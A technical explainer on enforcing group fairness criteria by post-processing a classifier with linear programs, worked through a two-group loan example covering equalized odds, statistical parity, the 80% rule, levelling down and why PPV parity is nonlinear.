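The base classifier fails the upper inequality by 0.175, because group B's selection rate is only 45% of A's. With A's rate held at 0.5, B's would have to reach 0.4, which means 160 loans instead of 90.

Some versions of the rule protect only one named group, so they need only one of the two inequalities. The named group's rate can then exceed the other group's by any amount, a violation in the other direction that Hardt and colleagues point out.

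Morina and colleagues also describe replacing the constraint with a large penalty, added to the loss whenever a rule breaks the 80% limit. Their printed formula applies the penalty when some ratio is greater than 0.8, which is always true, so the inequality should be reversed. Even then, the all-or-nothing penalty is not linear, so the problem is easier to solve with the constraint.

The legal status of the 80% rule is uncertain. The rule appears in federal guidelines, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind its interpretive rules in them. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, and that the EEOC does not expect this to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.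 The Justice Department has concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, which can make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, violate the Constitution.

### How ratios and differences diverge

Limits on ratios are stricter than limits on differences when rates are low. False positive rates of 0.01 and 0.05 differ by only 0.04, but one is five times the other. Ratio limits are looser when rates are high. For example, true positive rates of 0.95 and 0.77 satisfy an 80% ratio limit despite a gap of 0.18.

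If both groups in a pair have a rate of zero, their ratio is undefined, but the multiplied-out inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 and holds. A lender who refuses everyone therefore passes any ratio limit. If only one group in the pair has a rate of zero, no finite ε satisfies the constraint, so a zero rate for one group forces every other group's rate to zero.

Small groups can produce ratios close to this extreme. In their census experiment, Morina and colleagues estimated an ε of 8.14 for the false positive rates of the 20 groups, so the highest rate was roughly 3,400 times the lowest. They aimed to cut that ratio by a factor of 400, which they called ambitious. The resulting limit, ε ≈ 2.15, still allows one group's rate to be more than eight times another's.

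The result of a ratio limit also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. Suppose the true positive rates are 0.8 in A and 0.64 in B. Their ratio is exactly 0.8, so they pass an 80% limit. The false negative rates are 0.2 and 0.36, and 0.2 is only 56% of 0.36, so the same decisions fail an 80% limit on wrongful refusals. Exact equality and difference limits give the same result either way, because FNR is 1 − TPR and the groups' false negative rates therefore differ by the same amount as their true positive rates, here 0.16. A user of a ratio limit has to decide whether the harm lies in missing a benefit or in suffering a refusal. The same choice arises for selection rates and refusal rates.

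### Finding the smallest gap

Instead of fixing a tolerance, a lender can fix the number of errors it will accept and look for the smallest gap it can reach. This takes one extra variable, t, in place of α. For equal opportunity and at most 200 expected errors, the program is

minimise t
subject to −t ≤ 0.8·p1A + 0.2·p0A − 0.6·p1B − 0.4·p0B ≤ t
400 − 180·p1A + 180·p0A − 30·p1B + 230·p0B ≤ 200
all four probabilities between 0 and 1

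Without a limit on errors, the lender could reach t = 0 by refusing everyone. The base classifier makes 190 errors, so the limit allows ten more. Lowering p1A adds 225 errors per unit reduction in the gap (180 for every 0.8), while raising p0B adds 575 (230 for every 0.4). The best rule therefore uses all ten extra errors to lower p1A to about 0.944, which reduces the gap from 0.2 to about 0.156. With more rates or groups, the same t goes into every row, and the program minimises the largest gap.

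Finding the smallest ratio is harder because the constraint "rate in A ≤ k × rate in B" is no longer linear when k = e^ε is a variable. It multiplies k by the mixing probabilities, which are also variables. The usual remedy is to fix k, solve the linear program for the lowest loss, and check whether that loss is within the limit on errors. Any rule allowed at one k is also allowed at every larger k, so testing the midpoint of the remaining range rules out half of it. Ten linear programs narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000. With at most 200 errors, the ratio of A's true positive rate to B's can fall from 1.33 to about 1.26, or ε ≈ 0.23.

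If a criterion constrains only one rate, rescaling the variables can replace the search over k. Dividing all the mixing probabilities by the lowest group rate sets that rate to 1, and the limit becomes "every group's rate is at most k", which is linear. The bounds and the error limit also stay linear if we treat the divisor's reciprocal as another variable. Equalized odds still needs the search because it has a lowest TPR and a lowest FPR, and a single division cannot generally set both to 1.

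### More than two groups

With exact equality, each additional group adds only one equation per rate. If group A's rate equals B's and B's equals C's, then A's equals C's, so 20 groups require 19 equations per rate.

Tolerances do not carry over from neighbouring pairs of groups to all pairs. If three groups have approval rates of 60%, 56% and 52%, each neighbouring pair is within five percentage points, but the highest and lowest rates differ by eight. The direct approach is to compare every pair, with two inequalities per pair. For G groups, that makes G(G − 1) inequalities per rate, or 380 for 20 groups.

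Xian and Zhao avoid the pairwise comparisons by adding one free variable q for each rate, a central value that the solver chooses. Every group's rate must lie within α/2 of it:

q − α/2 ≤ rate in g ≤ q + α/2, for every group g

If such a q exists, no two rates can be more than α apart. Conversely, if no two rates are more than α apart, the point halfway between the highest and the lowest is a suitable q. The two formulations therefore allow the same rules. For example, with approval rates of 50%, 46% and 45% and an α of five points, q = 47.5% works because each rate is within 2.5 points of it.

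| Groups | Inequalities per rate, all pairs | Inequalities per rate, central value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 380 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 1,047,552 | 2,048 |

Equalized odds doubles these numbers and uses two central values. A similar method works for ratios. Under the 80% rule, a free variable M replaces the highest rate, and every group must satisfy 0.8·M ≤ rate ≤ M. This is also closer to the regulation's wording, which compares each group with the one selected most often.

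Using a central value does not reduce the number of groups. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 intersections, with 2,048 mixing probabilities. Xian and Zhao note this exponential growth and suggest adapting an iterative method by Michael Kearns and colleagues. That method treats fair classification as a game between a learner, who picks the classifier, and an auditor, who looks for groups that the classifier treats unequally.

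### Intersections of attributes

Checking one attribute at a time can miss large gaps. Suppose a lender approves 60% of young women and older men, and 20% of young men and older women, with all four groups the same size. Women, men, younger applicants and older applicants all have an approval rate of 40%. Statistical parity holds for gender and for age, even though young women and older men are approved three times as often as the other two groups.

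Morina and colleagues prove that a ratio limit that holds for all intersections also holds, with the same ε, for each attribute alone and for any subset of the attributes. The approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for younger and older women, so it lies between those two rates. The same is true for men, so the gap between women's and men's rates can be no wider than the widest gap between intersections. This argument also works for limits on differences. The weights are shares of the positives for true positive rates and shares of the negatives for false positive rates.

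A lender might want parity only between men and women, while still using separate mixing probabilities for each intersection. The parity constraint is still linear, because each gender's rate is a weighted sum of its intersections' rates, with fixed weights. This constraint is less restrictive and usually gives a lower loss, but it permits the pattern in the example above.

### Why a solution always exists

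The four fairness criteria never leave the linear program without a solution. If the lender approves everyone with the same probability c, whatever their group or prediction, every selection rate, TPR and FPR equals c. This is because a group's two coefficients in each row are a rate and one minus that rate, which add up to one. All the differences are then zero, and every ratio limit holds.

Hardt and colleagues note that such constant decisions satisfy equalized odds, and Xian and Zhao prove that they are always allowed in their more general framework. The mixing probabilities also lie between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot fall without limit and a best rule exists. The constant decisions limit how many errors the fairness criteria can require. Refusing everyone makes 400 errors in the example, so the best rule makes at most 400 under any combination of these criteria, at any tolerance.

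Other requirements, even linear ones, can remove this guarantee. If a lender demanded a TPR of at least 0.7 and an FPR of at most 0.1 in every group, no rule would qualify, because in group B an FPR of 0.1 allows a TPR of at most 0.6. Anyone setting minimum rates like those Mittelstadt and colleagues favour therefore needs to check that the classifier can achieve them.

### Combining criteria

To impose several criteria at once, the lender puts the constraint rows for all of them into the same program. Pichler and colleagues add linear fairness constraints to their own measure of satisfaction in the same way. The program still has a solution because constant decisions satisfy every row, but sometimes they are the only decisions that do.

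Exact statistical parity and exact equalized odds have this effect when base rates differ. Let T and F be the new TPR and FPR that both groups share under equalized odds. As shown earlier, their selection rates are then equal only if T = F. In each group, T − F is (p1 − p0) times the original difference between TPR and FPR, which is 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B. Neither is zero, so p1 = p0 in both groups, and the final decision ignores the prediction. Equal rates across groups then make all four mixing probabilities the same number c. The expected errors are

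400 − 180c + 180c − 30c + 230c = 400 + 200c

which is lowest at c = 0. The solver returns "no" for everyone, with 400 errors. If most applicants would repay, it would return "yes" for everyone instead.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* illustrates the conflict with 8,000 invented mortgage applications, in which a third of one group and a tenth of the other would repay on time:

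| | TPR, both groups | FPR | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Equalized odds only | 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.43 and 0.34 |
| Statistical parity and equal opportunity | 0.7 | 0.1 and 0.26 | 0.3 and 0.3 |

The classifier that meets both criteria selects 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, so its decisions don't help predict who will repay. A classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equal opportunity and still make useful predictions, but its false positive rate will be higher in the group with the lower base rate, where the lender must approve more future defaulters to reach the same selection rate.

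Tolerances reduce the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds. In the loan example the base rates differ by 0.25, so under exact equalized odds the selection rates differ by 0.25 × (T − F). If statistical parity has a tolerance of 0.05, T can exceed F by up to 0.2. Group B's predictions already limit T − F to 0.5, so with a tolerance of 0.125 or more, statistical parity adds no restriction to equalized odds. The 80% rule is stricter here. With exact equalized odds, it requires T to be at most 7/3 of F. The base classifier's TPR is four times its FPR in group A and six times in group B.

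## What the solutions look like: one example under each criterion

When false positives and false negatives count equally, no post-processed rule does better than the base classifier, which makes 190 errors. Meeting a fairness criterion means changing the base classifier's rule, and every change adds errors. In either group, the lender can refuse some applicants the classifier approved (lower p1) or approve some it refused (raise p0).

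Group A starts with the higher selection rate, TPR and FPR. Approving more people in A or refusing more in B would widen the gaps as well as add errors, which leaves two useful moves. Lowering p1A from 1 to 0 would add 180 errors, and raising p0B from 0 to 1 would add 230. Dividing these numbers by the coefficients in the constraint rows gives the errors added per unit of gap closed:

| Criterion | Gap to close | Lower p1A | Raise p0B |
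|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive-rate parity | 0.1 | 180/0.2 = 900 | 230/0.9 ≈ 256 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.2 | 180/0.8 = 225 | 230/0.4 = 575 |
| Statistical parity | 0.275 | 180/0.5 = 360 | 230/0.775 ≈ 297 |
| 80% rule on selection rates | 0.175 | 180/0.4 = 450 | 230/0.775 ≈ 297 |

In each row, the move that adds fewer errors per unit of gap closed can close the whole gap, so the best rule uses only that move. Under equal opportunity, for instance, any change to the four probabilities adds at least 225 errors per unit of gap closed. Closing a gap of 0.2 therefore adds at least 45 errors, and lowering p1A to 0.75 adds exactly 45.

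Which change adds less error depends on which applicants it affects. Four in five of A's approved applicants would repay, so refusing some of them lowers A's TPR quickly. Of B's 310 refused applicants, 270 would default, so approving some of them raises B's FPR quickly and its TPR slowly.

### The solved values

For false-positive-rate parity, p0B = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The lender approves one in nine of B's refused applicants, about 34 people, of whom 30 would default. For statistical parity, p0B = 0.275/0.775 ≈ 0.355. The lender makes 110 more loans in B, about 96 of them to people who would default. For the 80% rule, p0B = 0.175/0.775 ≈ 0.226.

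Equalized odds requires closing two gaps at once, and neither move can do that alone. Lowering p1A to 0.75 equalizes the true positive rates but leaves A's FPR at 0.15 against B's 0.1. Lowering it further, to 0.5, equalizes the false positive rates but pushes A's TPR down to 0.4. The lender has to combine the two moves so that both equations hold:

0.8·p1A = 0.6 + 0.4·p0B
0.2·p1A = 0.1 + 0.9·p0B

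Multiplying the second equation by four and comparing it with the first gives 3.2·p0B = 0.2, so p0B = 1/16 and p1A = 25/32.

In the table below, every probability not named stays at its original value, p1 = 1 or p0 = 0.

| Criterion | Changed probabilities | FPR and TPR in A | FPR and TPR in B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.6 | 190 |
| False-positive-rate parity | p0B = 1/9 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.644 | 215.6 |
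| Equal opportunity | p1A = 0.75 | 0.15 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.6 | 235 |
| 80% rule | p0B ≈ 0.226 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.303 and 0.690 | 241.9 |
| Equalized odds | p1A = 25/32, p0B = 1/16 | 0.15625 and 0.625 | 0.15625 and 0.625 | 243.75 |
| Statistical parity | p0B ≈ 0.355 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.419 and 0.742 | 271.6 |

Parts of this ranking hold for any classifier. Equalized odds can never add less to the loss than equal opportunity or false-positive-rate parity, because it includes both, and statistical parity can never add less than the 80% rule. The rest of the ranking is specific to this example and can change with the weights on the two kinds of error. If a false negative is weighted three times as heavily as a false positive, statistical parity adds 53 to the loss and equal opportunity adds 75. Kim and colleagues designed their diagnostic to make such comparisons on a given dataset, so that developers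 don't have to find the order by trial and error.

Equalized odds adds 53.75 errors here, less than the 70.6 that its two halves add separately, because lowering p1A narrows both gaps.

### Equalized odds as a point in the overlap

In the plot of TPR against FPR, both groups' parallelograms have corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A's other corners are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and B's are (0.1, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.4). Each group gets one point from its own parallelogram. Equal opportunity requires the two points to have the same TPR, and false-positive-rate parity requires them to have the same FPR. Equalized odds requires both groups to share a single point, which must lie in both parallelograms. Hardt and colleagues use this picture to explain their linear program.

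The overlap is itself a parallelogram. Its upper boundary leaves the origin along A's edge, where TPR is four times FPR, because B's edge is steeper there. It follows A's edge until it meets B's edge from (0.1, 0.6) to (1, 1), and then follows B's. The two edges cross where

4·FPR = 5/9 + (4/9)·FPR

which gives an FPR of 5/32 = 0.15625 and a TPR of 0.625, the rates in the table.

To see why this is the best point, note that the population has 600 people who would default and 400 who would repay. If both groups share one FPR and one TPR,

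expected errors = 600·FPR + 400·(1 − TPR)

The minimum is at a corner, so we need to check only four points. Refusing everyone, at (0, 0), gives 400 errors, and approving everyone, at (1, 1), gives 600. The corner at (0.15625, 0.625) gives 243.75. The opposite corner, at (0.84375, 0.375), gives 756.25, because there the lender mostly approves the wrong people.

Moving to the common point raises expected errors from 120 to about 159 in A and from 70 to about 84 in B. In B, 62.5 repayers now get loans instead of 60, but so do about 17 more future defaulters. Tang and Zhang warn that, in general, the common performance is no better than that of the worst-served group and is often worse. Each additional group adds another parallelogram, so the overlap can only shrink or stay the same.

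### How many probabilities need to be random

Most of the solved rules leave three of the four probabilities at 0 or 1, and equalized odds leaves two. This follows from the number of equations. Suppose a program has one fairness equation, and a rule satisfies it with two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The lender can raise one of them slightly and adjust the other so that the equation still holds. Errors change at a constant rate along this path, so moving in at least one direction adds no errors. The lender can keep moving in that direction until one of the two probabilities reaches 0 or 1. The resulting rule is at least as good and has only one probability strictly between 0 and 1.

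With k equations, the same argument works as long as more than k probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. Some optimal rule therefore has at most k random probabilities. Geometrically, it is a corner of the allowed region. For m groups the counts are:

| Criterion | Equations | Random probabilities, at most | With 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, equal opportunity or false-positive-rate parity | m − 1 | m − 1 | 19 of 40 |
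| Equalized odds | 2(m − 1) | 2m − 2 | 38 of 40 |

Under the first three criteria, at least one group therefore needs no randomness. When several rules tie for the lowest loss, a solver may return one that lies between corners and has more probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 than necessary. A solver that returns corners, such as one based on the simplex method, avoids this.

An inequality counts like an equation if the solution meets it exactly, and otherwise does not count. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, solved a program of this kind for 5,278 defendants with COMPAS scores, allowing gaps of up to 0.05 in both error rates. They used estimates of the outcomes people would have had if released, but the program has the same form. Two of the four probabilities in the solution are strictly between 0 and 1. The rule randomly changes 9%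 of Black defendants' "high risk" labels to "low risk" and 23% of white defendants' "low risk" labels to "high risk", and leaves all other labels unchanged.

### Shadow prices

The lender can also use the errors per unit of gap to calculate how many errors a tolerance saves. In linear programming, this figure is the constraint's shadow price, the rate at which the lowest loss falls as the constraint loosens. Under equal opportunity it is 225 errors per unit, so each 0.01 of allowed TPR gap saves 2.25 errors.

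A tolerance of 0.05 should therefore save 11.25 errors. To check, A's TPR may now be 0.65, so p1A = 0.65/0.8 = 0.8125, and the expected errors are

400 − 180 × 0.8125 − 30 = 223.75

which is 11.25 below 235. The price stays the same until the tolerance reaches 0.2, where the base classifier already qualifies and further tolerance saves nothing. For false-positive-rate parity, each 0.01 of tolerance saves about 2.56 errors, and for statistical parity about 2.97.

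Equalized odds has two prices, t for the TPR gap and f for the FPR gap. At the best rule, each of the two moves adds exactly as many errors as the gaps it closes are worth:

0.8·t + 0.2·f = 180
0.4·t + 0.9·f = 230

The solution is t = 181.25 and f = 175. These values give a second proof that the rule is optimal. Any change to the probabilities adds at least as many errors as the sum of the reductions in the two gaps, weighted by t and f. Closing both gaps therefore adds at least 181.25 × 0.2 + 175 × 0.1 = 53.75 errors.

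Loosening both limits by 0.01 at first reduces errors by about 3.56. With a tolerance of 0.05 on both rates, the best rule has p1A ≈ 0.820 and p0B ≈ 0.016, and makes 225.9 errors. Once the tolerance reaches 1/15, about 0.067, the lender no longer needs to approve anyone in B whom the classifier refused. From there the FPR limit no longer adds errors, and each further 0.01 reduces errors by only 2.25. This is typical of linear programs, where each further loosening of the same size improves the result by no more than the one before.

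In the picture of the parallelograms, a tolerance lets the groups' points separate, and each point moves back towards the one that would be best for its group alone. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes the same movement for classifiers built from scores, and gives an example where a tolerance of 0.05 removes the need for randomness. In the loan example, some randomness remains until the tolerance reaches 0.2.

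On the COMPAS data, Mishler and colleagues estimated that the base classifier was wrong for 36% of defendants, the rule with a tolerance of 0.05 for 39%, and the rule with exact equality for about 40%. In a simulation with larger initial gaps (0.23 in false positive rates and 0.40 in false negative rates), exact equality raised the error rate from 24% to 34%, which is about 40% more errors. They do not consider this increase substantial. In the loan example, equalized odds increases errors by 28%.

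### Levelling down

Under equal opportunity, the optimal solution lowers A's TPR to 0.6 with no gain for B. This is the levelling down that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to, and a better solver would not remove it because the solution is already optimal.

The objection is older than machine learning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces it to philosophers such as Derek Parfit, who discussed it as an argument against valuing equality for its own sake: if equality is good in itself, then making some people worse off and nobody better off is an improvement in at least one respect. Economists would call the result Pareto inefficient, because some group could do better without any group doing worse. Here, going back to the base classifier would reduce A's errors by 45 without making B worse off. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports a similar inefficiency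 in a different kind of method, one that adds a penalty for unfairness during training.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that this happens because equal opportunity requires the groups' true positive rates (TPRs) to be equal but leaves their level to be set by the accuracy objective. In the example, a common TPR of 0.6 results in 235 errors and a common TPR of 0.8 results in 305, so minimizing errors selects the lower rate.

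In the loan example, the whole adjustment falls on one group because, with only yes/no predictions and one equation, a single randomization probability is enough to satisfy the equation. The usual pattern is milder. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory code of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data, enforcing each of three criteria lowered the better-off group's rate and also raised the other group's.

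Equal opportunity can be reached without lowering A's TPR. The solution levels down because the loss treats a refused repayer and an approved defaulter as equally bad. If the loss weights a false negative c times as heavily as a false positive, lowering p1A adds (240c − 60)/0.8 to the loss per unit of gap closed, and raising p0B adds (270 − 40c)/0.4. The two are equal at c = 1.875. Between that ratio and about 4.69, the best rule leaves A's predictions unchanged and raises B's TPR to 0.8, and at higher ratios it approves everyone. In cancer screening, where a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary scan, weighting the errors by their actual harm may therefore be enough to prevent levelling down. Lenders usually lose more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan, so their c is usually below 1, which favours levelling down.

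#### A floor on each group's rate

The minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues favour are a more direct remedy, and such a floor is linear. For a TPR of at least 0.8 in B, the constraint is

0.6·p1B + 0.4·p0B ≥ 0.8

Group A already meets the floor. The best rule sets p0B = 0.5, which makes 305 errors and equalizes the true positive rates. Lowering the floor to 0.7 gives p0B = 0.25 and 247.5 errors, and halves the gap in true positive rates to 0.1. Equal opportunity with a tolerance of 0.1 leaves the same gap but makes only 212.5 errors, 35 fewer than narrowing the gap by raising B's rate.

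The floor of 0.8 gives 155 more people in B a loan, of whom 20 would repay and 135 would default. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept more false positives in the disadvantaged group as part of levelling up and want decision-makers to pay for the follow-up. In medical screening, a follow-up scan can identify most false positives, but a loan has no equivalent second test, and 135 defaults may leave group B worse off than before. The case for a floor is therefore much stronger in medicine than in lending.

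*OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit that supports minimum rates, notes that a group above the floor can still lose TPR if that improves accuracy. The toolkit therefore offers a separate option that forces levelling up. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* similarly rules out levelling down by combining equality with a baseline for each group. The linear program can do this by requiring each group's new TPR to be at least its original TPR. With these constraints added, equal opportunity has the same solution as the floor of 0.8, with 305 errors.

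*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) objects that "levelling up" is not a single criterion, because it does not specify which quantity must reach the threshold. In the loan example, raising B's selection rate to A's 0.5 results in 271.6 errors, while raising B's true-positive rate to A's 0.8 results in 305. Neither minimum protects people whom a loan would harm.

#### When one group's loss pays for another's gain

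*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down caused by a fairness method from levelling down that limited resources make unavoidable. The equal-opportunity rule above is an example of the first kind, because it makes 315 loans, 75 fewer than the base classifier, and gives none of the withdrawn loans to group B.

Now suppose the lender must make exactly 390 loans, as many as before. This adds one linear equation:

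300·p1A + 300·p0A + 90·p1B + 310·p0B = 390

Under equal opportunity, the best rule then has p1A ≈ 0.832 and p0B ≈ 0.163. About 50 loans move from A to B, and both groups have a TPR of 0.665. A still loses, but B's repayers now gain. The rule makes about 258 errors, 23 more than the rule that withdraws loans without reassigning them. A lender who enforces equal opportunity without fixing the number of loans should therefore check where the withdrawn loans go.

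Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for levelling down when scarcity means one group can gain only if another loses. They also discuss using it as a pressure tactic. When a lawsuit tried to block same-sex marriages, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the question. A developer could likewise degrade a model for the better-served group until its owner agreed to improve it for everyone. But withdrawing something from everyone can also be hostile. In 1971 the US Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. The linear program does not represent the motive for levelling down, so a lender who does it needs a justification from outside the program.

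Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that levelling down is easy to miss because fairness reports often give only the gap between groups. The gap is zero whether both true positive rates are 0.6 or 0.8. Reporting each group's rate before and after post-processing would show the difference.

### When the best rule ignores the predictions

Approving nobody and approving everybody satisfy every criterion solved above, including the 80% rule, and sometimes one of them is the best rule. This happens easily when positives are rare. Keep the classifier's error rates as they are, but let only 5% of each group be positive. With equal error costs, the equalized-odds corner found above has an expected loss of

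0.95 × 0.15625 + 0.05 × 0.375 ≈ 0.167

or 16.7%. Answering "no" to everyone is wrong only for the positives, so its loss is 5%, and the linear program returns that answer.

A lender minimizing errors would refuse everyone even without the fairness criterion. At these base rates, the base classifier would be wrong for 16.6% of the population, and refusing everyone would be wrong for fewer. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people, where a test that never detects it is more than 99% accurate.

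Under equalized odds, only the overall share of positives matters, because both groups have the same error rates. Moving from "no to everyone" to the corner adds 0.15625 false positives per negative and removes 0.625 false negatives per positive. If both kinds of error count equally, this reduces the loss only when there are fewer than four negatives for every positive, so positives must make up more than 20% of the population. In the original example they make up 40%.

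The remedy is to change the objective. At a base rate of 5%, the corner becomes better than refusing everyone once a false negative is weighted more than 4.75 times as heavily as a false positive. If nobody can agree on a weight, the user can instead fix the number of positive answers and maximize the true positives among them. Both the limit and the new objective are linear. This approach suits a health authority that can screen only a certain share of the population, a case Mittelstadt and colleagues mention.

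Unequal costs can cause the same collapse when positives are common. In the loan example under equalized odds, the best rule refuses everyone once a false positive costs more than 2.67 times as much as a false negative, and approves everyone once a false negative costs more than 3.375 times as much as a false positive. Mishler and colleagues found this problem in data from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where about a quarter of the calls led to another referral within six months. They allowed gaps of at most 0.01. Their rule predicted "no" for almost every call when false positives cost more than 1.5 times as much as false negatives, and "yes" for every call when false negatives cost more than twice as much as false positives. They note that some cost ratio always has this effect, because the rule uses only two yes/no facts about each case.

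A fairness criterion can also be the cause. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that for some populations, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant answer. One of their examples, scaled to 800 loan applicants in two new groups, C and D, looks like this:

| Group and original prediction | People | Would repay |
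|---|---|---|
| C, "no" | 300 | 135 |
| C, "yes" | 100 | 75 |
| D, "no" | 200 | 150 |
| D, "yes" | 200 | 160 |

Approving everyone makes 280 errors. Refusing the 300 people in the first row reduces this to 250, so the predictions are useful when no criterion applies. But these refusals lower C's TPR from 1 to 0.36, and equal opportunity then requires the same drop in D. The lender would have to refuse about 199 of D's 310 repayers, which adds about 137 errors, far more than the 30 removed in C. Refusing only part of the first row also adds more errors than it removes, so the best rule approves everyone.

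Here 65% of the applicants would repay, so positives are not rare, and both kinds of error have equal weight. The theorem covers classifiers that use every available feature, so retraining on the same features would not help in such a population. The collapse depends on the features leaving some outcomes uncertain. If the features determined exactly who would repay, a perfect classifier would satisfy equal opportunity with no errors.

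## Other fairness criteria: which stay linear and which do not

The four criteria so far are linear because they sort people by facts fixed before the lender decides. Other criteria, such as predictive parity (or PPV parity), sort people by the final decision. Predictive parity compares each group's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its approved applicants who would repay.

### The test for linearity

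*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a general form of the test: its training method allows any linear inequalities on conditional averages, provided that the condition does not depend on the classifier. The condition can be "among applicants who would repay" but not "among applicants who get a loan", because the classifier affects who gets a loan. Xian and Zhao exclude PPV parity from their framework for the same reason. The original prediction may appear in the condition, because post-processing leaves it unchanged. For instance, a lender could reverse the same share of original refusals in each group, which is the linear constraint p0A = p0B.

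Here is the test applied to six more criteria, with the base classifier's values:

| Criterion | What must be equal | Denominator | A | B | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | share of correct decisions | everyone in the group | 0.8 | 0.825 | yes |
| Equal average benefit | average benefit from the decision | everyone in the group | varies | varies | yes |
| Conditional statistical parity | selection rate among, say, high earners | the group's high earners | varies | varies | yes |
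| PPV parity | share of approved applicants who would repay | approvals | 0.8 | 0.667 | no |
| Equal false omission rates | share of refused applicants who would repay | refusals | 0.2 | 0.129 | no |
| Treatment equality | false negatives per false positive | false positives | 1 | 1.33 | no |

In the last three rows, both the numerator and the denominator are linear in the mixing probabilities. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) calls such ratios linear-fractional.

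A constraint that compares a linear-fractional quantity with a fixed number can be written as a linear constraint. For example, "at least 60% of the approved applicants in each group must repay" means that the number of approved repayers in each group must be at least 0.6 times the number of approvals, and both sides of that inequality are linear. The constraint becomes nonlinear only when the lender compares one group's ratio with another's.

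*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) introduced treatment equality and defines it as an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups. Under this definition, it does not fit the linear form of Agarwal and colleagues, although they list it among the criteria that form covers. A rule that keeps every original "yes" and approves one in 31 of B's refused applicants has a ratio of 1 in both groups. A rule that approves everyone has a ratio of 0 in both. If the criterion were linear, the rule halfway between these two would also pass, but its ratios are 0.167 in A and 0.114 in B.

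### Accuracy and average benefit

In terms of the mixing probabilities, the groups' accuracies are

accuracy in A = 0.5 + 0.3·p1A − 0.3·p0A
accuracy in B = 0.75 + 0.075·p1B − 0.575·p0B

The original predictions already give group A its highest possible accuracy, 0.8, so under accuracy parity the lender must make ten more errors in group B, for a total of 200. It can refuse a third of B's approved applicants or approve one in 23 of its refused ones. A solver may return either solution, although the first lowers B's true positive rate from 0.6 to 0.4 and the second raises it slightly. The extra errors are added to B even though its repayers are already twice as likely as A's to be refused. B's accuracy is higher despite those refusals because the lender correctly refuses its many defaulters.

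Refusing everyone violates accuracy parity here, because it is correct for half of group A and three quarters of group B. But deciding every application by a fair coin toss is correct half the time in any group, so the program always has a feasible solution.

Average-benefit criteria form a much broader family. Pichler and colleagues require every group to have the same average "happiness", a satisfaction measure that the user can define freely. The problem stays linear, as it does with costs that vary from person to person. Accuracy parity is a special case, and so are statistical parity and equalized odds, which need several benefit functions at once.

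In one synthetic example, two groups of loan applicants have the same chance of approval, but one asks for $50,000 more per loan. Enforcing equalized odds lowered accuracy from 83.3% to about 79.5% and still left a difference of $25,384 in average funding per applicant. Constraining average funding directly removed the difference and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Whether equal funding is fair depends on why one group asks for more, and the linear program contains no information about that.

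An equal average can also be worthless to the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a loan is worth +1 to a borrower who repays and −2 to one who defaults. The base classifier's average benefit is 0.2 per applicant in A and 0 in B, where the gains of 60 repayers cancel the losses of 30 defaulters. The constraint is

0.2·p1A − 0.7·p0A + 1.25·p0B = 0

The rule with the fewest errors sets p0A = 2/7. It approves about 86 of A's refused applicants, about 69 of whom would default, so A's average benefit also falls to zero. Expected errors rise from 190 to 241.4, and nobody in B gains anything.

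### Why PPV parity is not linear

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) argues that people who act on predictions care most about whether positive predictions are correct, for example whether a patient diagnosed as ill really is ill. Celis and colleagues give another example, in which police stop pedestrians on suspicion of carrying weapons. If the police find weapons less often when they stop members of one racial group, this suggests that they stop members of that group on weaker grounds.

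In the loan example, the two PPVs are

PPV in A = (240·p1A + 60·p0A) / (300·p1A + 300·p0A)
PPV in B = (60·p1B + 40·p0B) / (90·p1B + 310·p0B)

Setting them equal, multiplying out and dividing by 600 gives

6·p1A·p1B + 104·p1A·p0B − 21·p0A·p1B + 11·p0A·p0B = 0

Every term multiplies a variable of group A by a variable of group B. No cleverer rearrangement can turn this into linear constraints. The region that linear constraints allow always contains the midpoint between any two of its points, and this one does not. With p1 = 1 in both groups:

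| Rule | p0A | p0B | PPV in A | PPV in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/7 | 0 | 0.6667 | 0.6667 |
| Second | 1 | 3/23 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint | 9/14 | 3/46 | 0.5652 | 0.5680 |

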